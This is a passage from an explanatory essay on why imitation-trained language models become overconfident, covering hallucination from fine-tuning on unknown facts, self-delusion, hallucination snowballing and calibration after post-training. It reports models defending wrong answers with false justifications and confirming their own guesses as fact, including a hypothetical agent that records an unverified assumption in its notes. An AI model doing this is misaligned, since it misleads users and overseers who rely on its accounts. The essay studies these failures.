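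This is in one respect worse than the invoice example, where the clerks sometimes ask and the clone at least learns that asking is possible. Here the teacher knows where the reward is and has no use for the safe option, so the teacher never goes near the locked door, and the demonstrations never show what an uninformed agent should do. A clone of experts who never consult the manual has the same problem.

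Weihs and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where the goal is visible only at close range, varying how far teachers and students could see. Students learned better policies from teachers whose range of vision was closest to their own, so the best-informed teacher isn't necessarily the best one to copy. The researchers' own training method has the student imitate the teacher only in situations where it can reproduce the teacher's choice, and learn from reward in the rest.

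### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a similar argument to supervised fine-tuning in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, which reported on the talk, he suggested thinking of a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its training text. Fine-tuning then teaches the model what to do with those facts. When a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi", the model already has the fact and learns to report it. When the question is about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and *Solo* was not in the model's training text, the model learns to produce an answer it has no basis for. Schulman added that people who write fine-tuning data usually can't know whether the model already has the facts in their answers. He expected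 the same problem when a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) argues that when a model trains on a question it can't answer, it may memorise that question and answer, which does little harm, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. If the demonstrator is another model that says "I don't know", the student may also learn to withhold answers that it has.

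In Gao's argument, a clone that has learned the demonstrations perfectly is still overconfident in the situations it trained on. Schulman instead attributes overconfidence to how the model generalises to new questions, which only experiments can settle. Readers of Goldberg's post immediately disputed Schulman's argument. One asked why, if fine-tuning updates all the weights, the model wouldn't just learn that the film is called *Solo*. Another wrote that, in OpenAI's own published results, supervised fine-tuning had made models hallucinate less than the base model.

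In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of the conjecture, for which they cite both Gao and Schulman. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and a large set of short factual questions. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions.

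The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no damage. With 50 passes it learned them all, and accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple linear formula described the results well:

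$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the fine-tuning set. The formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. The harm also spread to kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning set. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had picked up a general habit of ungrounded answering.

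One of their results fits that reading poorly. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions the base model had known best, down from 95.6% at the early stopping point. A model that had only learned to guess when it didn't know the answer should still get those questions right, so something had damaged its access to facts it already had.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, investigated why fine-tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate. They first reproduced the effect in newer open models. In Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts, but stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts. Then they invented places and assigned them to countries.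 Half of the experiments used names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena", and half used random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If fine-tuning harms a model by training it to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should do the same harm, since the model knows nothing about either.

With a million invented facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4 points at every scale. At 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues also tried names partly made of identifier fragments, and the loss rose steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the names came to resemble real cities more. They attribute the loss to interference, in which the network stores similar names in overlapping ways, so learning a country for Bergadena disturbs what it has stored about Milan. The network's representations of real places moved about twice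 as far when the invented names looked like cities. A penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy of itself cut the original 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

This is good evidence against Schulman's mechanism as an explanation of Gekhman's main result. It isn't decisive, because a model can easily tell a random identifier from a city and might learn to make up answers only for identifiers. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model got right before fine-tuning, while Schulman and Gao were mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer.

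In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how familiar each question was by how well the base model did on it. In the first set, the correct letters for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. The correct letters for familiar questions were spread evenly in both sets. On new questions that the base model could answer, both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C.

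This is nearly the same as the invoice example, but in a real network. When each model could not determine which letter was right, it predicted the letters in the proportions in which they had appeared in training examples it could not answer. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess", and it minimises the loss.

They then fine-tuned three models on trivia questions. They trained the first on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that response more often as new questions became less familiar. The third was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but without any link to familiarity, and its tendency to abstain didn't vary with how unfamiliar a question was.

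Gekhman and colleagues found something similar when half of their fine-tuning set consisted of facts the model didn't know and they replaced those answers with "I don't know". Out of every 100 test questions, the model trained on the original answers got about 43 right and 57 wrong. The model trained on the relabelled set got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer the other 41 or so. Relabelling prevented most of the errors but also lost some correct answers.

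Both experiments support Gao's account of how imitation handles a knowledge gap, but they also limit its implications. The models learned to bluff when the demonstrations contained answers they didn't have, and to abstain when the demonstrations abstained on questions they couldn't answer, so the problem was a mismatch between the demonstrator's knowledge and the model's. Short trivia is an easy case because a developer can test the model on each fact, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a similar gain from rewriting fine-tuning answers to contain only claims the base model can consistently recall. The rewritten data reduced hallucination, but the model also covered fewer facts and refused more questions it could have answered. Simply letting the model write its own fine-tuning answers didn't improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

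### Copying someone who has seen the answer

In all these tests, the demonstrator and the model differ in many ways besides what they know. Self-distillation allows a cleaner comparison because the same language model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a problem with its solution, while the student sees only the problem. Both start with the same skills and style, so they differ only in whether they can see the solution.

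*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures how large that difference can be. Starting from the student's failed attempts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer in 37% of cases on its own and in 77% when it could see the reference solution. With an unrelated solution it reached 32%, so the gain came from the content of the reference solution. The paper also proves, for language models, that the best possible student matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over everything the teacher might have seen, and notes the connection to earlier work on imitation.

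A teacher that knows the answer "stops hesitating", according to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026). In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed. They counted ten words that tend to mark doubt, among them "wait", "maybe" and "check". The model used 182.5 of these words per response when working alone, but only 8.8 when it could see the full solution. Part of the drop is because the informed responses were only about a seventh as long, but the rate per thousand tokens also fell, from about 14 to 5.

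Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses, written either with or without the solution in view. The table gives the resulting scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME24 (from a competition) and MATH500.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 92.19 |
| Fine-tuned on responses written without the solution | 51.04 | 90.93 |
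| Fine-tuned on responses written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 65.52 |

Every response in both sets was correct, so a developer checking the data for errors would have found none. The model had learned to reason as if it had already read the solution, even on problems whose solution it hadn't seen. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to Gao's argument. It measures accuracy, but it bears on calibration because the training removed expressions of doubt while making the answers worse.

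The shorter responses leave open another explanation, that the model failed because it had learned to stop thinking too soon. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related test without an informed teacher. The researchers had models solve problems while suppressing their expressions of uncertainty, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of the resulting responses. All four models got worse at AIME24, which has only 30 problems. A version of the same 7-billion-parameter model fell from 15 solved to 9 (50% to 30%), and the other three each solved two to four fewer. The declines are consistent with Kim's account, but the numbers are small.

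Copied confidence isn't always harmful. Kim and colleagues report that in chemistry, self-distillation shortened answers and raised scores. They attribute the difference from mathematics to how varied the tasks are. If the test problems closely resemble the training problems, the student doesn't need to express doubt, because the informed teacher's direct route usually works for it too. An agent on a long, unusual job is more like the mathematics case.

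### Objections from the nature of text

The invoice example leaves out everything about the clerk, but real text usually contains some evidence of what its writer knew. Someone who begins a forum post with "can anyone tell me" doesn't know the answer, while a program's official manual is written by someone who knows the program. If an earlier line in the record shows the clerk looking up the account number, the clone can read the number too, so it has the same information the clerk had.

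Such context can also make things worse, because it may reveal that the writer knew the answer without revealing the answer itself. Suppose each record names the clerk, and senior clerks always know the account. A clone given a senior clerk's name can be expected never to ask, but it will still be right only 25% of the time. Developers create this kind of context whenever they describe a model as an expert in its instructions or fine-tune it on records from the best available workers.

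Pretraining text comes from many ignorant and hesitant people as well as from experts, but their hedging helps only if they tend to hedge about the things the model doesn't know. If 75% of the clerks asked for help, the clone would ask 75% of the time. But if it couldn't tell one invoice from another, the payments it did make would still be wrong three times out of four. Similarly, Kang's third trivia model was trained on plenty of "I don't know" answers but didn't learn when to give them.

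Writers and models are often ignorant of the same things, because few people know much about obscure subjects and there is little text about them. But people mostly write about obscure things when they happen to know about them. For example, PaLM 2-S never correctly answered a question about where Benedict is (it is in Hubbard County). Someone who mentions Benedict in writing has probably been there, and is unlikely to add "I think" when giving its location. Which tendency is stronger across a whole pretraining set is an empirical question that the fine-tuning experiments above cannot answer.

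The most serious objection is that a model may represent its uncertainty without stating it. The invoice clone gives each account a probability of 22.5%, so its uncertainty is visible to anyone who reads the probabilities. Other researchers have found that the probabilities base models assign are well calibrated. Schulman accepted the point in his talk, saying that models can often tell whether they know the answer to a simple question. Kang's second trivia model probably could not have learned to abstain on new unfamiliar questions unless it already distinguished them internally from familiar ones.

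So Gao's claim that the failure is silent holds for a user who sees one answer or a program that carries out one command, but not for a developer who can read the probabilities, or who runs the same step twenty times and sees the clone choose all four accounts. His argument still holds as a claim about how the clone acts, and the objection gives some reason to hope that developers can train or build something on top of the clone that acts better.

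However, an even spread over the four accounts can mean either that the model lacks the information to choose the right one or that any of them would do. If any account would have done and the clerks had used whichever came to mind, the records would look the same and the clone would learn the same 22.5% for each, but every payment would be right and asking would waste time. The log loss on these records doesn't reward the model for distinguishing the two cases.

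## The view that an imitator mistakes its own actions for evidence

The invoice clone pays from the right account only a quarter of the time, and when it pays from a wrong one, it can make a second error by confirming that the account was correct. Suppose every payment record ends with a note from the clerk telling the supplier that the money came from the correct account. In these records, a payment from account 2 means that account 2 was correct. After the clone picks account 2 at random, the best prediction of the next line is therefore a confident confirmation, so the clone writes one. It would do the same after picking any of the other three accounts.

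*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "self-delusion" for a model's mistake of treating its own action as evidence about a hidden fact that the demonstrator knew. The model first chooses badly because it lacks the demonstrator's knowledge, and self-delusion then leads it to continue as if the choice had been good.

The argument predates today's language models. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) introduces it with a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses the model to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to her data set, since they only reflect the model's existing assumptions. If the source of the data then responds to her simulated values, she has to include them in her calculation, because the new data depend on them, but she still mustn't count them as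 evidence about the source. An agent is in the same position at every step, because its actions affect what happens next but aren't evidence about a fact it hasn't seen.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues give a minimal example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. Here $\theta$ is the box with the prize and $a$ is the box that someone opens. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens the box with the prize. A clone learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

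The expert opens each box half the time, so the clone gives each a probability of 1/2 and picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it now updates on that pick in the way that suits the expert's picks, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a=1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

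The clone is certain that box 1 holds the prize, and it would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one, but it finds a frog half the time. The same calculation would be correct for someone watching the expert, because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

To repair it, Ortega and colleagues use the do-operator, a notation from the study of cause and effect. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand is not. Writing $do(a=1)$ instead of $a=1$ marks the second kind of event, in which something sets the value from outside and so cuts its link to its usual causes. The clone's pick is of this kind, because the location of the prize had no influence on it. Whatever the probability $q$ of picking box 1, it is the same for both arrangements, so it cancels:

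$$P(\theta=1 \mid do(a=1)) = \frac{q \times \tfrac12}{q \times \tfrac12 + q \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12.$$

The links that run forward in time remain. Which box the clone opens still determines what it finds, and what it finds is real evidence.

The correction doesn't improve the clone's first pick, which wins the prize half the time with or without it. But a clone that treats its own pick as an intervention has a reason to look again before promising anyone the prize.

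The recordings don't determine which calculation the clone should use, because evaluating an intervention requires knowing what caused what. If someone had put the prize into whichever box the expert opened, the recordings would look the same, and the clone would be right to be certain after its own pick.

### Repeated choices

With more than one round, the imitator gets feedback and might be expected to recover. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where one arm pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25% of the time. The demonstrator knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator is given all these probabilities but not told which arm is best.

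The paper shows three runs of twenty rounds for each way of updating. When the imitator conditioned on its past pulls, it came to favour one arm in every run, and in two of the three runs that arm was a wrong one. In the worst run it pulled a bad arm 19 times and won 5 times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on, and in the last five rounds of each run, it pulled the best arm 14 times out of 15 in total.

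This follows from the stated probabilities. The table gives the factor by which one pull multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than a given other arm, is the best.

| Result of the pull | Conditioning on the pull | Treating it as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays | 18 | 3 |
| The arm doesn't pay | 2 | 1/3 |

A losing pull should divide the odds that an arm is the best one by three. But the demonstrator is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any given bad one, so an imitator that treats its own pull as evidence also multiplies the odds by six. The odds therefore double after a loss. Copying a better demonstrator makes this worse. If the demonstrator pulled the best arm 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5%, a losing pull would multiply the odds by 12.

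The printed runs are illustrations and, on their own, weak evidence. In them, the imitator also sticks with one arm more than the set-up implies, since even an imitator that was certain of its arm should pull it only 60% of the time.

At each round, an imitator that treats its own actions as interventions draws one hypothesis about the hidden fact according to the hypothesis's current probability, acts as the expert for that hypothesis would, and updates only on the result. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) proves that, under mild assumptions, it converges to the behaviour of the expert best suited to the situation.

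### From boxes to text

For a language model, every token is either something it observed or something it did. Take a conversation of four words in which a person supplies the first and third, and the model supplies the second and now has to predict the fourth. Let $\theta$ be anything the writers of the training text knew or intended that the text doesn't reveal. Ordinary prediction weights each possible $\theta$ by how well it explains all three words. But the model produced the second word without access to $\theta$, so the correct weighting counts only how well $\theta$ explains the person's two words. If the first three words are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the two weightings differ by a single factor:

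$$P(\theta \mid w_1, w_2, w_3) \;\propto\; P(w_2 \mid w_1, \theta) \times P(\theta \mid w_1, do(w_2), w_3).$$

The extra factor, $P(w_2 \mid w_1, \theta)$, favours whatever hidden facts would have led a human writer to choose the model's word.

Training on recorded text with the log loss produces predictions that include this factor, even if the developers don't know what $\theta$ is.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is answering a question about a research paper, can't identify the author, and guesses "Maxwell". This adds a sentence naming Maxwell as the author to the model's context. In its training text, people who wrote such sentences had usually seen the paper, so the model's later predictions treat Maxwell's authorship as settled. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food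 assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again.

On this view, the bias remains however much data or capacity a model has. More data and a bigger network bring the model closer to the true distribution of recorded text, and a model that matches that distribution mistakes its own actions for evidence. Some other faults of imitation shrink as prediction improves, including those that the method DAgger was designed to address.

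The conclusion applies to models trained on recordings of people who knew things the recordings leave out. Predicting such recordings doesn't train a network to discount its own tokens as evidence, though a large network may be capable of learning to.

### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a form of training that does give the model a reason not to treat its own actions as evidence. The developer draws a hidden fact at random and tells the expert but not the model. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals what they would have done at this point, and the developer scores the model's prediction by its log loss on that answer. The developer discards the expert's answer and adds the model's own action to the history, and the environment responds to the model's action.

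Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching because the model learns from an action that the expert would have taken but didn't. For observations they keep the ordinary log loss. The model chose the actions in these histories without knowing the hidden fact, so the actions carry no information about it, and a network that fits the histories learns to ignore them. In the box game, half of the model's picks reveal a frog, so the best prediction after any pick is a 1/2 probability of a frog. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network ends up with the interventional probabilities.

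Recordings can't supply this in general. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the model in training picks box 2. The recording contains no response to that pick. The developer can't switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, because the prize was in box 2 in that one. Even a data set containing every possible sequence would have this problem, because the hidden location of the prize influenced every recorded action. A developer who knows the rules of such a simple game could fill in the missing response. But web text involves countless hidden facts, and there is no expert to ask about them. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

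Conversation makes learning harder still, because either the user or the chat model can produce any word, and the model has to learn what each word implies in both cases. Three symbols with two possible values each have 8 possible histories, but there are 64 if each history also records which symbols the model generated.

An imitator can still learn to investigate from recordings. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that models trained only on recorded data can learn strategies for finding out what causes what, particularly when the data include explanations. It also reports that confounding remains a challenge for such learners. The two results can be reconciled by considering what the demonstrator knew. A programmer hunting for a bug doesn't know where it is, so her early steps reveal no hidden fact, and a clone can copy how she searches.

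### Expecting its own next moves to be bad

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about the future, called predictor-policy incoherence. It can arise when a developer asks a predictive model to act like someone who succeeds, for instance by starting the text with a marker of success. The model then favours first moves that were common in successful attempts. But whether a first move led to success depended on how well whoever made it continued, and the model may continue much better.

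Their example is a game of three rounds, in each of which the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Such a player starts with a diamond and wins 1/8 of the time, and starts with a heart and wins 1/4 of the time. Among winners, therefore,

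$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/4} = \frac13.$$

A model that imitates winners starts with a heart two times out of three. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would win every time, because all winners who started that way kept playing diamonds, and it would do the same. The model chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the other two. It wins 2/3 of its games, when it could win all of them.

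The remedy is to train the model again on its own successful games. Its later moves are now good ones, so diamonds look better, and the chance of starting with one goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this works in general. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for a policy, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and $\mathcal{G}(\pi)$ for the same policy restricted to attempts that succeed. They define incoherence as the total distance between the two,

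$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s D_{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid s)\bigr),$$

where $D_{KL}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. If the first policy gives every action some chance, and the developer keeps replacing $\pi$ with $\mathcal{G}(\pi)$, the incoherence goes to zero and the policy approaches an optimal one. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, take the mathematics further.

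This error tends to make an agent underconfident, so it avoids plans that need several good steps in a row, even though it could carry them out. Self-delusion can also make the same agent overconfident about the steps it has already taken.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on both errors, with very small models. For self-delusion they used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and the other five changed, and the recorded experts always knew the full code. A model trained on these recordings learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping switches, and it predicted the same after its own guesses. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, which they labelled as failures when the lock stayed shut. The model learned that it was guessing, and the gap between its predictions and the real outcomes fell from 1.39 to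 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still didn't have the code.

To study incoherence, they used tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moves at random. A model trained on every possible game and then asked for wins scored 0.71 on average when it moved first, with a draw counting as half a win. After two rounds of training on its own games, it scored 0.83. Their estimate of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but the higher score could come from the extra practice alone.

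Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output goes back into its training corpus as ordinary text, retraining will only confirm its delusions. The padlock model also trained on its own output, so it mattered that the environment had labeled the failed attempts.

### Evidence from language models

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found a pattern of this kind in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models answered "yes" or "no" before working through the steps. ChatGPT was right on about 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on about 17%.

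The wrong answers came with false justifications. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime because 13 × 745 equals 9677. When Zhang and colleagues showed each model its own false claims in a separate session, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as wrong and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for this pattern, in which a model commits to an answer and then supports it with claims it can identify as false. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first removed all the errors about senators and many of the others, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a snowballed claim.

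Self-delusion would explain this well. A person who writes that a number isn't prime has usually found a factor, so the most likely continuation is a factor. But other mechanisms could also explain it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations between words. For example, a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely, regardless of what the writer knew. Varying whether the apparent writer was in a position to know would help separate the two accounts, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do that. Their models had also been through post-training, so imitation may not be the only cause.

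Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long factual answers from Qwen3, a family of open models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more accurate overall, since only 29% of its claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 74% for the smallest. Errors might cluster because some topics are harder, so Chakrabarti repeated the comparison on answers that contained both kinds of claim and still found the link. Difficult passages within an answer could also explain this result.

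Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which is low when a model's sampled continuations agree in meaning. It was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that started a run. A detector that relies on disagreement between samples would therefore be less sensitive to the later claims. This is the snowballing finding closest to what Ortega and colleagues' argument predicts, because the model's uncertainty falls after a guess without any new information.

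In a separate experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the choice of tokens at risky points, which cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the two models fixed, but it used the stronger model's probability for each candidate token, so some of the reduction may come from that model's knowledge.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models the same error either as outside input or as part of their own output, and they often corrected it only when it came from outside. The rate of this "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% over fourteen open models. Self-delusion alone doesn't explain why models would correct their own errors less often, because an imitator conditions on all text in the same way.

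*Self-Correction Bench* attributes the blind spot to training data in which writers seldom correct themselves. Appending "Wait" to a model's output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. One would expect this of an imitator, since people who write "wait" have usually just noticed a mistake. If this reading is right, the model treats the inserted word the same way it treats a bad guess, as evidence of something the writer would have known.

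To discount its own actions, a model first has to distinguish them from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested this on successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by measuring how spread out its next-token probabilities were while it read its own answers and those of other models. The base model showed essentially no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the probabilities were more concentrated when the model read its own text, but only if that text appeared as the assistant's turn. After further post-training, the difference appeared in every format. Post-trained models therefore have at least one prerequisite for treating their actions as interventions, but the paper didn't test whether they use it that way. More concentrated probabilities also mean the models are more confident when reading their own text, which could make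 self-delusion worse.

### When observations reveal the hidden fact

Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that if the observations reveal the hidden fact, the model has nothing left to infer wrongly from its actions. They expect many practical domains to be close to that case.

In the box game, the clone's overconfidence shrinks as its clue becomes more reliable. Suppose the clue points to the right box with probability $q$, and the clone picks each box with the probability that the clue implies. After any pick, the clone is certain that it has found the prize, but it is right only $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ of the time. It is overconfident by 50 points when the clue is useless ($q = 0.5$), 32 points when the clue is right 80% of the time, and about 2 points when the clue is right 99% of the time.

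Retrieved documents, search results and the contents of a file are clues of this kind, so a model that has the paper in its context shouldn't make the Maxwell mistake. Agents can also gather clues as they work. If an agent moving a billing program guesses that the first of two databases is the live one, a query for recent transactions may show whether it is right. The danger is greater when the agent doesn't run the query and writes in its notes that the first database is live. When it reads that note fifty steps later, the note has the same form as a line from the company's documentation.

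Later feedback helps only if it is strong enough to outweigh the evidence the model takes from its own guess. An error message stating that the database has been out of service for a year would be enough, but a few missing transactions might not be, just as the imitator at the slot machine rated an arm higher after pulling it and losing.

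## The view that imitation yields calibration and later training spoils it

Researchers have mostly found that base models assign well-calibrated probabilities to answers, and that calibration gets worse during post-training. These findings seem to contradict Gao and Ortega's argument that training a model to imitate people makes it too confident.

### Multiple-choice tests before and after post-training

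Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Their questions included every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. When the answer options were labeled with letters, the probabilities that the largest models gave to those letters closely matched how often the options were right. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Within BIG-Bench, calibration was not noticeably better on tasks with higher accuracy.

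The 52-billion-parameter model could also judge its own free-form answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, which were right more often when it gave them a P(True) above 50%. A model might do this by recognising which questions are hard in general, without tracking what it knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues ran their P(IK) training on two models with similar ability but different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

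Anthropic trained some of its models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. Those models looked miscalibrated, but one simple correction made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. The correction raises every probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2.5, for example, a split of 90% to 10% between two options becomes about 71% to 29%. The correction doesn't change the order of the options, so in this case RLHF seems to have distorted the scale of the models' confidence without destroying much of the information in it.

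OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made a similar comparison on a more capable model, checking the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in MMLU questions against its accuracy, before and after post-training. *Degradation of Model Calibration from Post-Training Alignment*, a page of 1cademy course notes, describes the match as near-perfect before post-training and impaired afterwards. But OpenAI also reports that post-training improved the model's factuality, so a model can become more accurate and less well calibrated at the same time.

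Few developers have published such measurements since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the later evidence comes from open models, whose base versions outsiders can run.

### From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

A lettered option is a single token, so the log loss trains its probability directly. A full-sentence answer can be worded in thousands of ways, and the training objective doesn't group them by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why base models should be semantically calibrated anyway.

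Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's samples agree, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the shared answer by 9/14 and rescaling would lower the model's confidence to 60%. The average log loss for predicting whether the answer is the shared one would fall from about 0.696 to 0.673, and the loss for predicting the wording of a given answer would stay the same. Training that minimises log loss ought therefore to correct this overconfidence.

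To make the idea general, write $x$ for the question, $z$ for a complete response and $c$ for the model's semantic confidence. An adjustment is a rule $\tau$ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. It changes the probability of a response to

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} e^{\tau(c)}\, p(z \mid x) & \text{if } z \text{ gives the model's most common answer,} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

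In the example, $\tau(0.7)$ is about −0.44. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its average log loss. The proof considers very small adjustments. Let $r$ be 1 if the most common answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As the adjustment grows from zero, the loss starts to change at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - r)\bigr].$$

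If accuracy differs from confidence at some level, some $\tau$ makes this rate negative, so an adjustment can reduce the loss. If accuracy equals confidence at every level, the rate is zero for every $\tau$. Because the loss is convex, larger adjustments can't reduce it either.

This theorem applies to any model, however it was produced. Nakkiran and colleagues need two further claims to reach a conclusion about real base models, and they can prove only weaker versions of both.

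One of these claims is that a pretrained model will already have learned any easy adjustment that reduces its loss. In support, Nakkiran and colleagues cite a proof that minimising the loss over one class of networks leaves no further reduction that somewhat smaller networks could make. They also argue that image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident because their developers care about accuracy and keep training after the loss on new examples has started to rise. Developers of language models, they say, watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

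The claim is plausible, but removing miscalibration reduces the loss only slightly. A more general version of the theorem implies that an average calibration error of $\varepsilon$ adds at least $2\varepsilon^2$ to the log loss per answer. An error of 10 percentage points adds at least 0.02, while an error of 2 points can add as little as about 0.0008. Pretraining can reduce the loss by more in many other ways, so only experiments can show how small an error it will remove.

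The other claim is that the adjustments are easy to learn. This isn't obvious, because a model writes one token at a time. To make a Paris-type answer less likely, it has to change the probability of its first token, before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the change has a simple form. The model multiplies each candidate token's probability by

$$1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(c)} - 1\bigr)\, g$$

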